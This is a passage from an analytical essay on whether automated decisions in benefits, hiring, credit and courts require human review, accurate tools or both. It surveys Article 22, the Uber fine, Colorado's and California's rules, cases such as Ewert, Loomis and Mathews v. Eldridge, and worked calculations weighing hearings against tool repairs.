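Grant and colleagues' broader theory requires much less of most decisions. They distinguish finding out the facts about someone from deciding how to treat them. A decider need not be human to find facts properly, but it must use methods that are accurate enough, must not ignore available evidence that would help the person, and must not rely on evidence that it would be wrong to use.

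A risk score might rate a defendant as dangerous because of a long criminal record. A neurologist might then testify that a brain tumour, since removed, caused the crimes. A judge who ignored this and followed the score would treat the defendant unfairly, however accurate the score was on average. A language model could at least take the testimony into account.

The ban on improper evidence is harder for a language model to satisfy. One hiring tool learned to favour applicants called Jared, and Amazon abandoned another that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". When a system's rules are hidden, its owners may never discover such a bias. A claimant's letter can reveal a lot about their race, sex and education, so a language model could pick up the same kind of bias, even if the hearing it conducts seems courteous.

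Grant and colleagues accept that human officials have hidden biases too, and say this can be a reason not to rely on officials either. They often prefer a simple statistical model whose rules people can inspect, citing research in which such models did better than human experts and about as well as more complicated models. Their theory is therefore a reason to reject many opaque tools, but not to return the decisions to officials. This puts them closer to Huq than their criticism of AI might suggest.

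### Should there be a right to a human decision?

Susienka concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some grave cases. Susienka names Huq among the advocates of such a right, but Huq's article argues against it.

In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* interview, Tasioulas describes the right to a human decision as a right to have a human decide in the first place, rather than a right to appeal an AI decision. This follows from the argument about answerability. If the machine's result normally stands, in most cases nobody has decided anything, and only the people who appeal get a person who will answer to them. But such a right would rule out a tool even where everyone affected would prefer it.

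In *From digital rights to international human rights*, Shany argues that the right to a human decision-maker is becoming a human right, which everyone has and nobody can lose, and which states must protect. Shany wrote in 2023 that a growing number of laws and treaties contained some version of it. Some versions ban certain decisions, while others let people opt out or appeal. Their spread shows that lawmakers are worried about machine decisions, but they may be worried for different reasons, and the reason determines which version to adopt.

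In *On the "Right to a Human Decision"*, Eggert (2024) considers three possible reasons for such a right: dignity, the wish for a judge who can grasp moral reasons, and democratic values. Eggert thinks the right can be justified, but that justifying it is surprisingly complicated and the resulting right may go further than its supporters intended. Broader principles of justice might often do more good than an individual right.

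In the MiDAS case, a right to a human decider would have given each claimant an official, but Michigan's officials used the same logic trees. A general duty not to accuse people without evidence of intent would have protected everyone, including those who didn't know they had rights. An individual right is more useful to someone with a particular grievance who wants a particular person to respond to it.

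### What people prefer

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, reports two experiments on how fair the public thinks human and AI judges are. People rated human proceedings as fairer, but the gap shrank when the AI judge offered a hearing and gave interpretable decisions. In some circumstances, people thought an AI proceeding was no less fair than a human one.

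The gap arose mainly because people doubted that the AI would be accurate and would consider the case thoroughly. Doubts about whether litigants could voice their opinions, or whether the judge would understand their perspective, mattered less. So most of the preference for humans in these experiments doesn't support Susienka or Tasioulas, whose arguments assume that the machine gets the answer right. That part of the preference might fade if people saw good evidence that the AI was accurate.

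Reuben Binns and colleagues ran three experiments for a 2018 paper whose title quotes a participant's complaint that an algorithm was "reducing a human being to a percentage". They varied the style of explanation people received for algorithmic decisions, such as those about loans. The style mattered mainly when people could compare several. Participants worried about arbitrary decisions, crude generalisations and a lack of dignity. But the study didn't test whether a human decision would have bothered them less, so it is better evidence about explanations than about who should decide.

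People with more at stake may feel differently. Tasioulas quotes the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who found that the criminal offenders she worked with preferred a human judge even when they knew the human might make more errors, though Dhami herself would choose the algorithm. Susienka cites a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI. Shany accepts that some people would rather have a machine decide about them.

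Someone who has faced prejudiced officials might have excellent reasons to prefer an AI judge, and Susienka would let such people have one. This is sensible if the right to a human judge exists to protect the defendant, who can then give it up. It is harder to reconcile with Susienka's other concern, that judges and citizens lose their sense of responsibility when they hand serious decisions to machines, because one defendant's consent doesn't prevent that.

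### Is a hurried official enough?

In December 2024 an arbitrator in California heard ten days of evidence in a dispute between customers and the video game company Valve. According to Globes' *Can AI "illusions" invalidate an arbitration award?*, the arbitrator told the lawyers about an upcoming trip to the Galapagos Islands and hoped to finish the case before leaving. The arbitrator issued the decision in the first week of January and flew out that day. One of the losing customers asked a federal court to cancel the decision, alleging that it contained invented facts and that the arbitrator had in effect handed the job to AI. When Globes published its account in 2026, the court had not ruled.

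Nobody has proved the allegation, and the customer's evidence included a ChatGPT assessment that AI had written parts of the text, which isn't worth much. But if the allegation were true, something would be badly wrong even though a human held the hearing and signed the decision. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision has already set aside an arbitration award because of overreliance on AI.

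A hurried official who signs whatever the tool produces would meet Shany's concern about status, at least formally, because a person is officially in charge. If the official might one day be a claimant, this arrangement could also satisfy Brennan-Marquez and Henderson. It wouldn't satisfy Susienka, who doubts that a power to override is enough, because the pressure to agree with the machine is strong. Grant and colleagues say that someone who defers without further thought adds nothing, but they see no problem with a judge who consults a tool and then examines the case carefully.

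Tasioulas's position is less clear. The official can be made to answer for the decision, but can't honestly explain it. When critics say that real judges fall short of the ideal, Tasioulas replies that human judgment makes the ideal possible, and that this possibility has value. That is a fair defence of a court that sometimes falls short, but a weak defence of an office where staff have too little time for anyone to live up to the ideal.

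So the strongest arguments for a human require a careful one who has the time to understand a case and the power to change the result. If defendants have a right to a human decision for the reasons Susienka gives, the rushed bail hearings in the mid-Atlantic study probably violated it, even though no language model was involved.

### Which decisions need a person?

No agency can provide that much attention for every decision, and few people would want it to. Susienka would reserve human decisions mainly for matters of liberty, health and relationships, and would leave the exact limits to public debate. Tasioulas agrees that the right can't cover everything, and accepts that its value has to be weighed against greater accuracy and lower costs.

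Whether a human should hear a case seems to depend on more than how serious the outcome is. Someone who loses a benefit can lose their home, but the question may be whether they earned more than a fixed amount in March, and a person adds little to that calculation. A small fine for dishonesty does less damage, but it is also an accusation of wrongdoing, and it is reasonable to want a person to take responsibility for it.

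An agency can divide a single case using Grant and colleagues' distinction between finding facts and deciding how to treat someone. In Michigan, a machine could have compared wages with benefit weeks, shown claimants the results, and corrected the figures when claimants sent in their pay stubs. An official would then have considered only the cases in which someone really had been overpaid, and decided whether that claimant had meant to deceive. Because wage averaging was behind so many of the reversed findings, getting the wages right would have removed many false accusations before the official's review and left more time for the remaining cases.

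## Which remedies do current laws require?

Few lawmakers have chosen only to repair the tool or only to have a person review the case. The European Union requires both, but in separate laws. Colorado repealed its main requirements for preventing bad decisions before those requirements took effect. The law that replaced them mostly helps people after a bad decision has been made.

Decision subjects get some access to a person under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, California's regulations on automated decisions, and Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*. The California and Colorado rules apply from 1 January 2027. The four sets of rules differ most in how much of the decision a machine has to make before anyone gets a remedy.

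| Rules | What triggers the remedy | What the person can get | What counts as a real human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A serious decision based solely on automated processing | Human intervention, a chance to give their view, and a way to contest the decision | Not defined in the article |
| UK 2025 Act | A serious decision with no meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention, and a way to contest the decision | "Meaningful" involvement, which ministers can define further |
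| California | A significant decision in which a tool substantially replaces human judgment | An opt-out or an appeal to a person | Someone who understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and can change the decision |
| Colorado | A bad result that a tool materially influenced | Correction of data, and human review if commercially reasonable | A trained person who considers the evidence, doesn't default to the output, and can override it |

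### Article 22 and the Uber fine

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly serious way. An organisation can automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person get a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. A law that authorises automation must include its own suitable safeguards. Article 22 therefore combines human review with the person's participation, which many review procedures leave out.

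Huq reads the article as an opt-out, which would leave people to object for themselves. The Dutch data protection authority treats it as a prohibition, and in August 2026 fined Uber €824,990,000 for violating it. The fine was almost 2% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), and the legal maximum is 4%.

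The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber's system temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently closed their accounts if the ratings stayed low. A French human rights group brought complaints from 171 drivers. The Dutch authority handled them because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. It examined incidents between 2018 and 2022, and also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation. Uber has since stopped the violations, but it has appealed and no court has given a final judgment. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that a company spokesperson told Reuters that Uber's policies include human review and a chance to dispute decisions.

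The French regulator, CNIL, which worked on the case with its Dutch counterpart, explained in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the suspensions fell under the rule because of the "complete absence of human intervention". Even a system that never accused an honest driver would have broken the rule, because accuracy isn't one of the three exceptions. This fits a procedural justification better than an outcome-based one, although lawmakers may also have expected people to catch errors.

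Other parts of the GDPR require organisations to keep personal data accurate and allow people to have wrong data corrected. A recital, an explanatory passage that is not binding on its own, also calls for sound statistical methods and measures to minimise errors.

The drivers receive none of the fine and would have to claim compensation separately. Their complaint reached the French regulator in 2020, so anyone Uber wrongly suspended in 2019 waited about seven years for a ruling that is still under appeal. Uber could also comply by adding a reviewer while keeping the same ratings threshold. If the threshold was the problem, the reviewer would need permission to depart from it. National Law Review advises companies that routinely approving a system's recommendations probably isn't enough, and that the reviewer needs both sufficient information and authority.

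#### Proposed changes, and the UK's looser rule

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new text would list the cases in which full automation is allowed, instead of starting with a right against it. It would also let an organisation treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. The part of the package that became law in 2026 amended the EU's AI Act but did not change Article 22. In November 2026 Mills & Reeve still described the existing right and its three exceptions as the law.

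The UK has already gone further by letting organisations automate serious decisions on the basis of their "legitimate interests", meaning their own reasonable aims, provided that these outweigh the effect on the person. They don't need a contract, a specific law or consent. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, face tighter limits. In return, organisations must tell people about the decision and let them respond to it, contest it and get a human to intervene.

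An EU company needs one of a few permissions before it automates a decision, while a British one can often go ahead if it offers an appeal. The British approach protects people only if they use the appeal. If they appeal as rarely as Medicare Advantage patients do, most wrongful denials will go uncorrected.

### Colorado drops repair and keeps review

In 2024, Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, run a risk management programme, assess each tool's impact every year and report problems to the attorney general within 90 days. The legislature repealed the law before it took effect, and its replacement contains none of these duties (Jones Walker, *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone*, 2026).

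The new law still requires developers to tell the companies that use their tools about known limitations, and ordinary discrimination law still applies. But nobody has to show in advance that a tool is accurate. Colorado's approach is nearly the opposite of what Huq proposed, since people refused by a tool can ask for a human review but have no claim to a better tool.

The company first gives notice that it uses a tool. If the result is bad for the person, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language. The person can then ask how to correct wrong personal data and can request "meaningful human review", which the Colorado General Assembly defined in unusual detail. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, training for the job, and enough information to understand the tool's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind its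 output. They must also consider the available, relevant primary evidence and must not default to the tool's output.

This definition would have helped Catherine Taylor, because a reviewer who looked at primary evidence would have had to ask whose convictions they were. The ban on defaulting to the algorithm's output is harder to enforce, because how often reviewers override it doesn't show whether they read the files.

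#### What people can correct

Taylor could also have used the right to correct data, because whether a conviction belongs to someone is a matter of fact. But the law doesn't require companies to correct opinions, predictions or scores. In August, the Colorado Department of Law (2026) published draft rules, later revised, that give the example of a tenant who has to pay a deposit of two months' rent instead of one after a tool scored their risk of damaging the property at 82 out of 100, based on credit score and rental history. The landlord would have to disclose the risk score. If the underlying records were right, the tenant couldn't have that score corrected, even if it was unreasonable, and could only ask for human review.

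An averaged wage is hard to place in either of these categories. A claimant would call it a false statement about their earnings, while the agency might call it a calculation from accurate data.

Under the same draft, a company that refused someone because information was missing would have to say what was missing, but wouldn't have to accept that information until the person requested human review. The statute requires reviewers to consider evidence but, unlike Article 22, doesn't mention the person's point of view.

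#### "To the extent commercially reasonable"

In Colorado, a company has to offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", but the rules the state adopted on 19 November 2026 limit when it can refuse. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the relevant factors include the possible harm to the person, the cost and technical feasibility of the review, and the availability of qualified staff. A company that refuses a review must support its reasons with specific evidence.

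The August draft was stricter in some ways than the statute. It presumed that review was required when a decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic need, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. According to the law firm Seyfarth, it also required that, where feasible, the reviewer be someone other than the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate and be able to do the review without the tool's help. A subordinate may be reluctant to overturn a boss's decision, and a reviewer who needs the tool's help can hardly check the tool.

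The factors that National Law Review lists don't include the tool's error rate or the reviewer's reliability, which also determine whether a review is worthwhile. A company could therefore have to offer reviews that add more errors than they remove, if the reviews are cheap and the stakes are high. That would make sense if Colorado's lawmakers think people are owed a second look even when it doesn't reduce errors. If the aim is to reduce errors, the company should at least have to check a sample of its reviewers' decisions.

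#### Who can enforce it

If a company refuses someone a review, that person can't sue under the new law, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, unless the violation can't be fixed or the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year's work, assuming the department would need extra staff time equal to two-fifths of a full-time job.

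The department has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complained that this promise doesn't bind the attorney general. A rejected job applicant might instead complain that the department would give low priority to an ordinary, careless refusal to review their case, since it is neither egregious nor intentional.

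Enforcement may also start late because the AI company xAI has challenged the law in federal court. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days after the final rules are adopted to ask the court to block the law, and the attorney general can't enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

The law probably wouldn't have covered MiDAS, because it excludes technology used for fraud prevention. It lists public benefits among the decisions it covers, but the Department of Law said in October 2026 that it doesn't apply to state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). It might still apply to a private contractor that decides benefit claims. People whom an agency falsely accuses of fraud would have to rely on older protections, such as the constitutional right to due process.

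### California's three ways to comply

California's rules apply to businesses that exceed a certain size or get their main income from personal data. These businesses must either let people opt out of the tool or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the result, according to *A view from DC*, a column for an association of privacy professionals (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

The business chooses whether to offer an opt-out or an appeal, and it has a good reason to prefer appeals. An opt-out requires a second process that is ready for anyone who asks, including people the tool would have approved. An appeal costs the business money only when someone files one, and many people won't. But an appeal can succeed too late to help the decision subject. An applicant rejected by a landlord's screening tool may win an appeal after another tenant has taken the apartment, while opting out beforehand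 would have avoided the automated refusal.

The third option applies to hiring and admissions. A business does not have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the tool solely to assess how well applicants would perform, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. This comes close to making Huq's position law, because applicants have no right to human review if the tool is good enough.

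It also has the weakness that Huq's critics would expect. Cen and Raghavan's admissions tool, which had no data on work experience, might still work well overall, and then an applicant it wrongly rejected would have no right under the rules to appeal to a person. The business is also the first to judge whether its tool works, and it saves the cost of appeals if it decides that the tool does.

### Duties to get the tool right

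The EU's AI Act focuses more on the quality of the tool. Its list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring, school admissions and decisions on public benefits. Developers of AI for these uses must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and state that level in the instructions. Their training data must be relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible. The Act sets no numerical threshold for accuracy, so much will depend on technical standards and who sets them.

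The same Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Developers must design these systems so that the people supervising them can understand their limits, resist automation bias and override their results. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. According to National Law Review, a system can count as high-risk even if a human formally makes the final decision.

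This oversight takes place while the system is in use. It doesn't require a complaint, and the person affected has no part in it. The Act gives that person a right to an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, but no right to have the decision changed. To get it changed, they need Article 22 or some other law, so a European who wants both remedies has to combine two sets of rules.

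The accuracy and oversight duties for the listed uses do not apply until 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk category, so it is unlikely to help many people before then.

Some of the crudest tools may never have to meet the AI Act's accuracy requirement. The Act isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, which fairly describes MiDAS's logic trees. Article 22 applies to automated processing of any kind. A European version of MiDAS might therefore have had to provide human review without having to meet the accuracy requirement.

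#### Ewert v. Canada

Courts have sometimes ruled that laws written long before machine learning require users to check the tool. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences in Canada, objected to five psychological and statistical tools the prison service used to assess prisoners' risk. Researchers had developed and tested them mostly on people who weren't Indigenous. Canadian law requires the service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is as accurate as possible.

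In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada held that this duty covers the results of such tools and that the service had broken it. Officials had known since 2000 of concerns that the tools might be less accurate for Indigenous prisoners, and had never properly investigated them. Ewert didn't have to prove that his own scores were wrong, or even that the tools were biased. The court rejected his constitutional claims.

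The remedy was a declaration that the service had broken the law. To keep using the tools, the service would have to find out whether they worked for Indigenous prisoners, and it might have to stop using them if they didn't. Huq proposes this sort of right, and the declaration has the same gap as that proposal because it didn't reopen any decision about Ewert.

#### K.W. v. Armstrong

An American court required both remedies in a case about disability care. Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities under Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes. After many of the budgets fell, the state at first refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret. The litigation showed that officials had built the formula after discarding about two-thirds of the records they had collected, because the data were incomplete or made no sense.

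In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal district court held that the state's budget formula produced arbitrary results and so violated due process. The court required the state to fix the formula, test it regularly, explain budgets better, and give people a workable way to challenge them. American judges usually decide due process claims like this one with the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*.

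The two parts of the order depend on each other. With appeals alone, hearing officers would have compared each budget with a number nobody could justify. A better formula would still have missed some unusual needs, and a person can't point those out without knowing how the state calculated its figure.

### When a nominal human is enough

Wisconsin's Supreme Court reached a very different result in *State v. Loomis* (2016), allowing judges to consider COMPAS risk scores at sentencing. Loomis argued that defendants have a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and that he couldn't test the score because the company kept its method secret. The court replied that he could check his answers to the questionnaire and the public records behind the score. It also relied on the judge's freedom to disregard the score.

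Checking the inputs would have helped Taylor, but it would not help someone who thinks the tool produces the wrong result from correct answers. The court knew that nobody had validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population. It required a warning about this and said that such tools need regular monitoring, but it upheld the use of the score without requiring a validation study first.

Canada's prison officials, like the Wisconsin judge, could use their own judgment, and their tools also lacked proper validation for the people they assessed. The Canadian court still held the prison service responsible for finding out whether the tools worked. The laws differed, since Ewert could rely on an explicit duty of accuracy. But the Wisconsin court accepted the judge's discretion in place of evidence about the tool, which wasn't an option in Canada.

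Some statutes allow a similar substitution at an earlier stage. Suppose 400 people apply for a job, a tool ranks them, and a manager interviews the top 20. Under California's rules, the tool doesn't count as replacing human judgment if the manager knows how to interpret the ranking, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. The employer then doesn't have to offer the other 380 applicants an opt-out or appeal, or show that the tool works.

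That test requires more than a signature on a form, and a manager who never looks past the top 20 would probably fail it. But it covers only what the manager does, not how well, so most of the bail judges whose decisions were worse than a risk score's would have passed it.

EU law has a similar gap because Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automation. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to lend. Article 22 can therefore still apply when a bank employee is involved at the end of the process.

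Colorado avoids most of the problem by basing coverage on whether the tool influenced the decision. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) points out that the state has no general exception for tools whose output a human reviews. Under the adopted rules, a ranking can count as a material influence even if the manager makes the final choice, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026). The applicant in 300th place could at least ask for a review, though the employer might answer that reviewing hundreds of rejections isn't commercially reasonable.

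A rule that covers decisions influenced by a tool should also be easier to apply than one that covers only decisions made without a person. Michigan's own estimates of how many fraud findings were automated differed widely. Lawyers could dispute whether the employee who entered Hyon Pak's old answers took part in the decision, but MiDAS clearly influenced it.

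## How can accuracy and participation be weighed against each other?

An agency that owes people both an accurate tool and a chance to respond still has to decide how much to spend on each. American courts handle part of this problem with a method that comes from a dispute over one man's disability benefits.

### Mathews v. Eldridge

Eldridge began receiving Social Security disability benefits in 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In March 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire about his health, and he answered that he was no better. After getting reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, the agency told him in writing that it thought his disability had ended, and why. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence of his disability. His payments stopped after July.

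He could still have asked for a reconsideration and then a hearing, with back pay if he won, but the whole process took more than a year. He sued instead, arguing that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing before the payments stopped. The Supreme Court had given welfare recipients that right in *Goldberg v. Kelly*.

Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, ruled against him on behalf of six of the eight justices who took part. To decide how much procedure the Constitution requires, a court should consider:

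- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and how far more procedure would reduce that risk
- the public interest, including the cost of the extra procedure

Powell didn't turn these into a formula, but a simple version says that extra procedure is worthwhile if

*r* · *V* > *C*

where *V* is the harm of wrongly losing the benefit, *r* is the reduction in the chance of that happening, and *C* is the cost per person. Suppose an earlier hearing costs $2,000, including benefits paid during the wait, and cuts the chance of a wrongful termination from 10% to 5%. The hearing is then worth its cost if a wrongful termination does more than $40,000 of harm.

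The answer depends heavily on how a judge estimates each quantity. Powell thought the harm was usually smaller than in *Goldberg*, because disability benefits don't depend on financial need and a family that became poor enough could apply for other aid. Justice Brennan, dissenting, called this speculative. The Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and a creditor had taken their furniture, so the parents and children slept in one bed.

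Powell also expected a hearing to prevent few errors, because most disability decisions depend on medical reports, which doctors can explain well in writing. The two sides had offered reversal rates from 3.3% overall to 58.6% among reconsidered decisions that people appealed. Powell gave these figures limited weight, partly because claimants could add new evidence at any stage, so a reversal might reflect that evidence rather than a mistake in the original decision. This is a fair criticism of the statistics, but someone who wins with new evidence has still gone without the money for a year, and an earlier hearing might have brought out the evidence sooner.

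Powell warned that money spent protecting people who probably don't qualify may leave less for people who do. Similarly, spending on appeals can leave less money for fixing the tool.

A court could reach a different answer as circumstances change. *Adaptable Due Process* argues that welfare has changed enough since the 1970s that courts may need to reweigh the factors. More recipients now have jobs, so attending a hearing can mean missing work. Agencies also cut off benefits through automated decisions that are hard to challenge, and the lawyers who might help recipients have less funding.

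### What the test leaves out

Mashaw, in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, objected that the test emphasises technique and neglects the values that due process might serve. Powell's opinion gives some reason for this concern, because it values a hearing by the errors it would prevent and describes Eldridge's "sole interest" as receiving his income without interruption. Powell gave no weight to any interest Eldridge might have had in being heard for its own sake.

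But Powell also wrote that the Court has consistently required some form of hearing before anyone finally loses a property interest. Solum concludes that judges can use the balancing test to choose the timing and form of a hearing, but not to eliminate hearings.

In *A Matter of Principle*, the legal philosopher Dworkin (1985) identifies a different omission, the "moral harm" of a wrong decision. This is the injustice itself, as distinct from "bare harm" such as pain or lost money. If a state wrongly executes someone who is old and very ill, the bare harm may be small, but the moral harm is enormous. Wrongly taking away a benefit is also an injustice once Congress has given people a right to it. Dworkin thinks the Court made a serious mistake if it counted only the bare harm, though the result in Eldridge's case might have been the same. Counting moral harm would increase *V* in the formula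 above.

The importance of accuracy doesn't give people a right to the most accurate procedure possible. Juries of 25 might be slightly more accurate than juries of 12, but a state doesn't wrong every defendant by using the smaller number. Dworkin argues that people have a right to procedures that give the risk of injustice its proper weight, consistent with the rest of the law. This standard is useful for criticising MiDAS, because a state that pays for a full trial before fining a petty thief would have trouble explaining why an unanswered questionnaire was enough for a finding of fraud.

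Dworkin is less sure that a hearing has value apart from accuracy. People may dislike faceless decisions, but an ordinary cost-benefit analysis can include that dislike. Yet he thinks we would feel that punishing someone without a trial was unjust to them, even if we were certain of their guilt. He suggests that this feeling has to do with officials concluding something discreditable about a person without hearing them, but leaves open what the harm is. On this view, someone accused of fraud has a better claim to a hearing than someone whose benefits end because their back has healed.

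### Four ways to weigh them

Solum describes three models of procedural justice, based on accuracy, balancing and participation, and rejects each as a complete theory. An agency choosing between repairs and hearings could draw four approaches from these models.

#### Accuracy alone

In the accuracy model, a procedure is just if it applies the law correctly to the facts. An agency that accepted this would choose whichever remedy prevented more errors. Solum objects that nobody would spend without limit to prevent the last few errors, and that courts often leave a final judgment in place even when someone can show it was wrong.

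Accuracy can mean getting one decision right ("case accuracy") or getting more decisions right in the long run ("systemic accuracy"). A deadline for filing lawsuits can improve systemic accuracy by making people sue while the evidence is fresh, but someone with a good claim who files a day late will lose. Reopening one person's file can conflict with repairing the tool in the same way.

Solum usually puts accuracy in the individual case first. On this view, a rule may sacrifice accuracy in one case for accuracy overall only if officials announce it in advance and people can comply with reasonable effort. A deadline for sending in pay stubs could pass this test, provided claimants hear about it. Wage averaging couldn't, because claimants can't control how their employers report wages.

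#### A single scale

On a single scale, an agency adds up everything good about a procedure and subtracts its costs. Solum writes the total as

*U* = *S* + *A* + *B* − *C*

where *S* is people's satisfaction with taking part, *A* is the benefit of accuracy, *B* is any other benefit and *C* is the cost. Someone who thinks that being heard has value even for people who don't enjoy it could include that value in *B*.

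Fairness between the two sides may matter as well as the total number of errors. In one of Solum's examples, a procedure makes errors in 20% of cases, half of them against each side. A new procedure makes errors in only 15% of cases, but always against the plaintiff. For a benefits agency, this would mean replacing 10 wrongful denials and 10 wrongful grants in every 100 cases with 15 wrongful denials. The tool would be more accurate, but claimants would be worse off. Solum thinks fairness might rule out such a change. He would accept a new procedure that made errors against plaintiffs in only 5% of cases and none against defendants, because both sides would face fewer errors than before, even though the risk would still be unequal.

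#### A guaranteed minimum

An agency could guarantee everyone a basic chance to take part, then spend the rest of its money on accuracy. The minimum might be a clear notice, the main reasons for the decision, and a chance to reply in writing to someone who can change the result. The agency would add further participation only if it prevented errors.

The hard part is setting the minimum level of participation. If the rule is badly written, a statement that nobody reads, as happened with MiDAS, would be enough. Requiring a long hearing with lawyers, however, might leave no money to repair the tool.

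#### A right that accuracy can't buy out

Under the participation model, the process itself makes a result fair. Solum rejects that model but still ranks participation above accuracy. He puts the two in "lexical order", which means an agency must satisfy the right to take part before it considers accuracy.

Solum's right is fairly modest, which makes this ranking less extreme than it sounds. It entitles people to notice and an equal, meaningful chance to present evidence and arguments. If notifying or hearing someone isn't practicable, an adequate legal representative can take their place. In practice, the right is close to a guaranteed minimum that officials can't suspend to save money. A more demanding right would guarantee everyone a hearing in person, which officials couldn't replace even with a much better tool.

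### What is a hearing worth?

In the invented example of an agency that refuses 10,000 people, hearing 290 appeals reduced the number of errors by 41, while a repair reduced it by 100. Suppose the agency can afford only one of these. Let *h* be the value of a hearing apart from its effect on the result, measured in avoided errors. Choosing appeals makes sense only if

41 + 290*h* > 100

so *h* must be more than 59/290, or about 0.2. An agency that chooses the appeals is treating five hearings as worth at least as much as one avoided error.

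This assumes that all errors are equally bad. The appeals correct 60 wrongful denials but create 19 wrongful grants, while the repair prevents 100 wrongful denials. If a wrongful denial is instead *w* times as bad as a wrongful grant, a hearing must be worth more than (40 + 19/*w*)/290 avoided wrongful denials for the appeals to be the better remedy.

| Harm of a wrongful denial compared with a wrongful grant | Value a hearing must exceed, in avoided wrongful denials |
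|---|---|
| Half as bad | 0.27 |
| Equally bad | 0.20 |
| Five times as bad | 0.15 |
| Wrongful grants do no harm | 0.14 |

If a wrongful denial does $5,000 of harm and a wrongful grant does $1,000, each hearing has to be worth about $755 for the agency to prefer appeals. Even if the agency ignores wrongful grants, each hearing still has to be worth something, because the repair prevents 40 more wrongful denials than the appeals do.

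The answer also depends on who benefits from being heard. The agency rightly refused 190 of the 290 people who appeal. If hearings are a form of respect, those 190 should count, since the state owes them respect too. If only the 100 people it wrongly refused count, each hearing must be worth about 0.59 of an avoided error. But if the opportunity to be heard is what matters, as Solum argues, all 10,000 people count, and each opportunity must be worth only about 0.006 of an avoided error. This makes appeals much easier to justify, but only if all 10,000 people know that they can appeal.

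An agency might also be able to guarantee everyone a basic chance to respond for much less than full hearings cost. Suppose written appeals cost a quarter of the budget and prevent a net 15 errors, while the rest pays for a partial repair that prevents 75. The total of 90 is 10 fewer than a full repair would prevent, compared with 59 fewer under full hearings. This makes sense if much of the value of being heard comes from having any real chance to answer, and longer, more formal hearings add less.

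#### Is there really an exchange rate?

Many people will object to making this calculation at all. If an agency refuses to hear you, a gain in accuracy equal to a fifth of someone else's decision hardly answers your complaint. Solum argues that because people disagree deeply about whether all values can be reduced to one measure, a state shouldn't justify a procedure by claiming that they can.

In *Defending Cost-Benefit Analysis*, DeLong replies to a similar ethical critique by Steven Kelman that people who use cost-benefit analysis don't have to be utilitarians. They put dollar values on other benefits because they need some way to compare unlike things when they have to choose. Whatever the agency in the example spends its budget on, it gives up something else.

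DeLong is right that the agency can't avoid choosing, but its choice doesn't show what a hearing is worth. The agency may have paid for hearings because a court ordered it to, or because nobody calculated what a repair would achieve. If someone believes participation is a right, their choice shows only a lower limit on *h*, because they would choose the appeals at 0.2 and perhaps at much higher values too.

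If the same money could pay for a repair that removed all 500 errors, anyone who still preferred the appeals would have to value each hearing at more than 1.6 avoided errors. Probably few people would, so many who say that accuracy can't make up for the loss of a hearing may really mean that the gain in accuracy would have to be large.

An agency can use these figures without knowing the correct dollar value of a hearing. Dworkin thinks we can express the weight of an injustice only by asking which gains would justify risking it and which wouldn't. If a state pays $755 for a hearing about a parking permit but refuses to pay $200 for one about fraud, it has its priorities wrong.

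### When people help choose the tool

People can also participate as a group by helping to decide whether to use a tool and what it should do. Each such decision affects everyone, so both the benefits and the mistakes can be much larger than in an individual appeal.

#### Flint's water pipes

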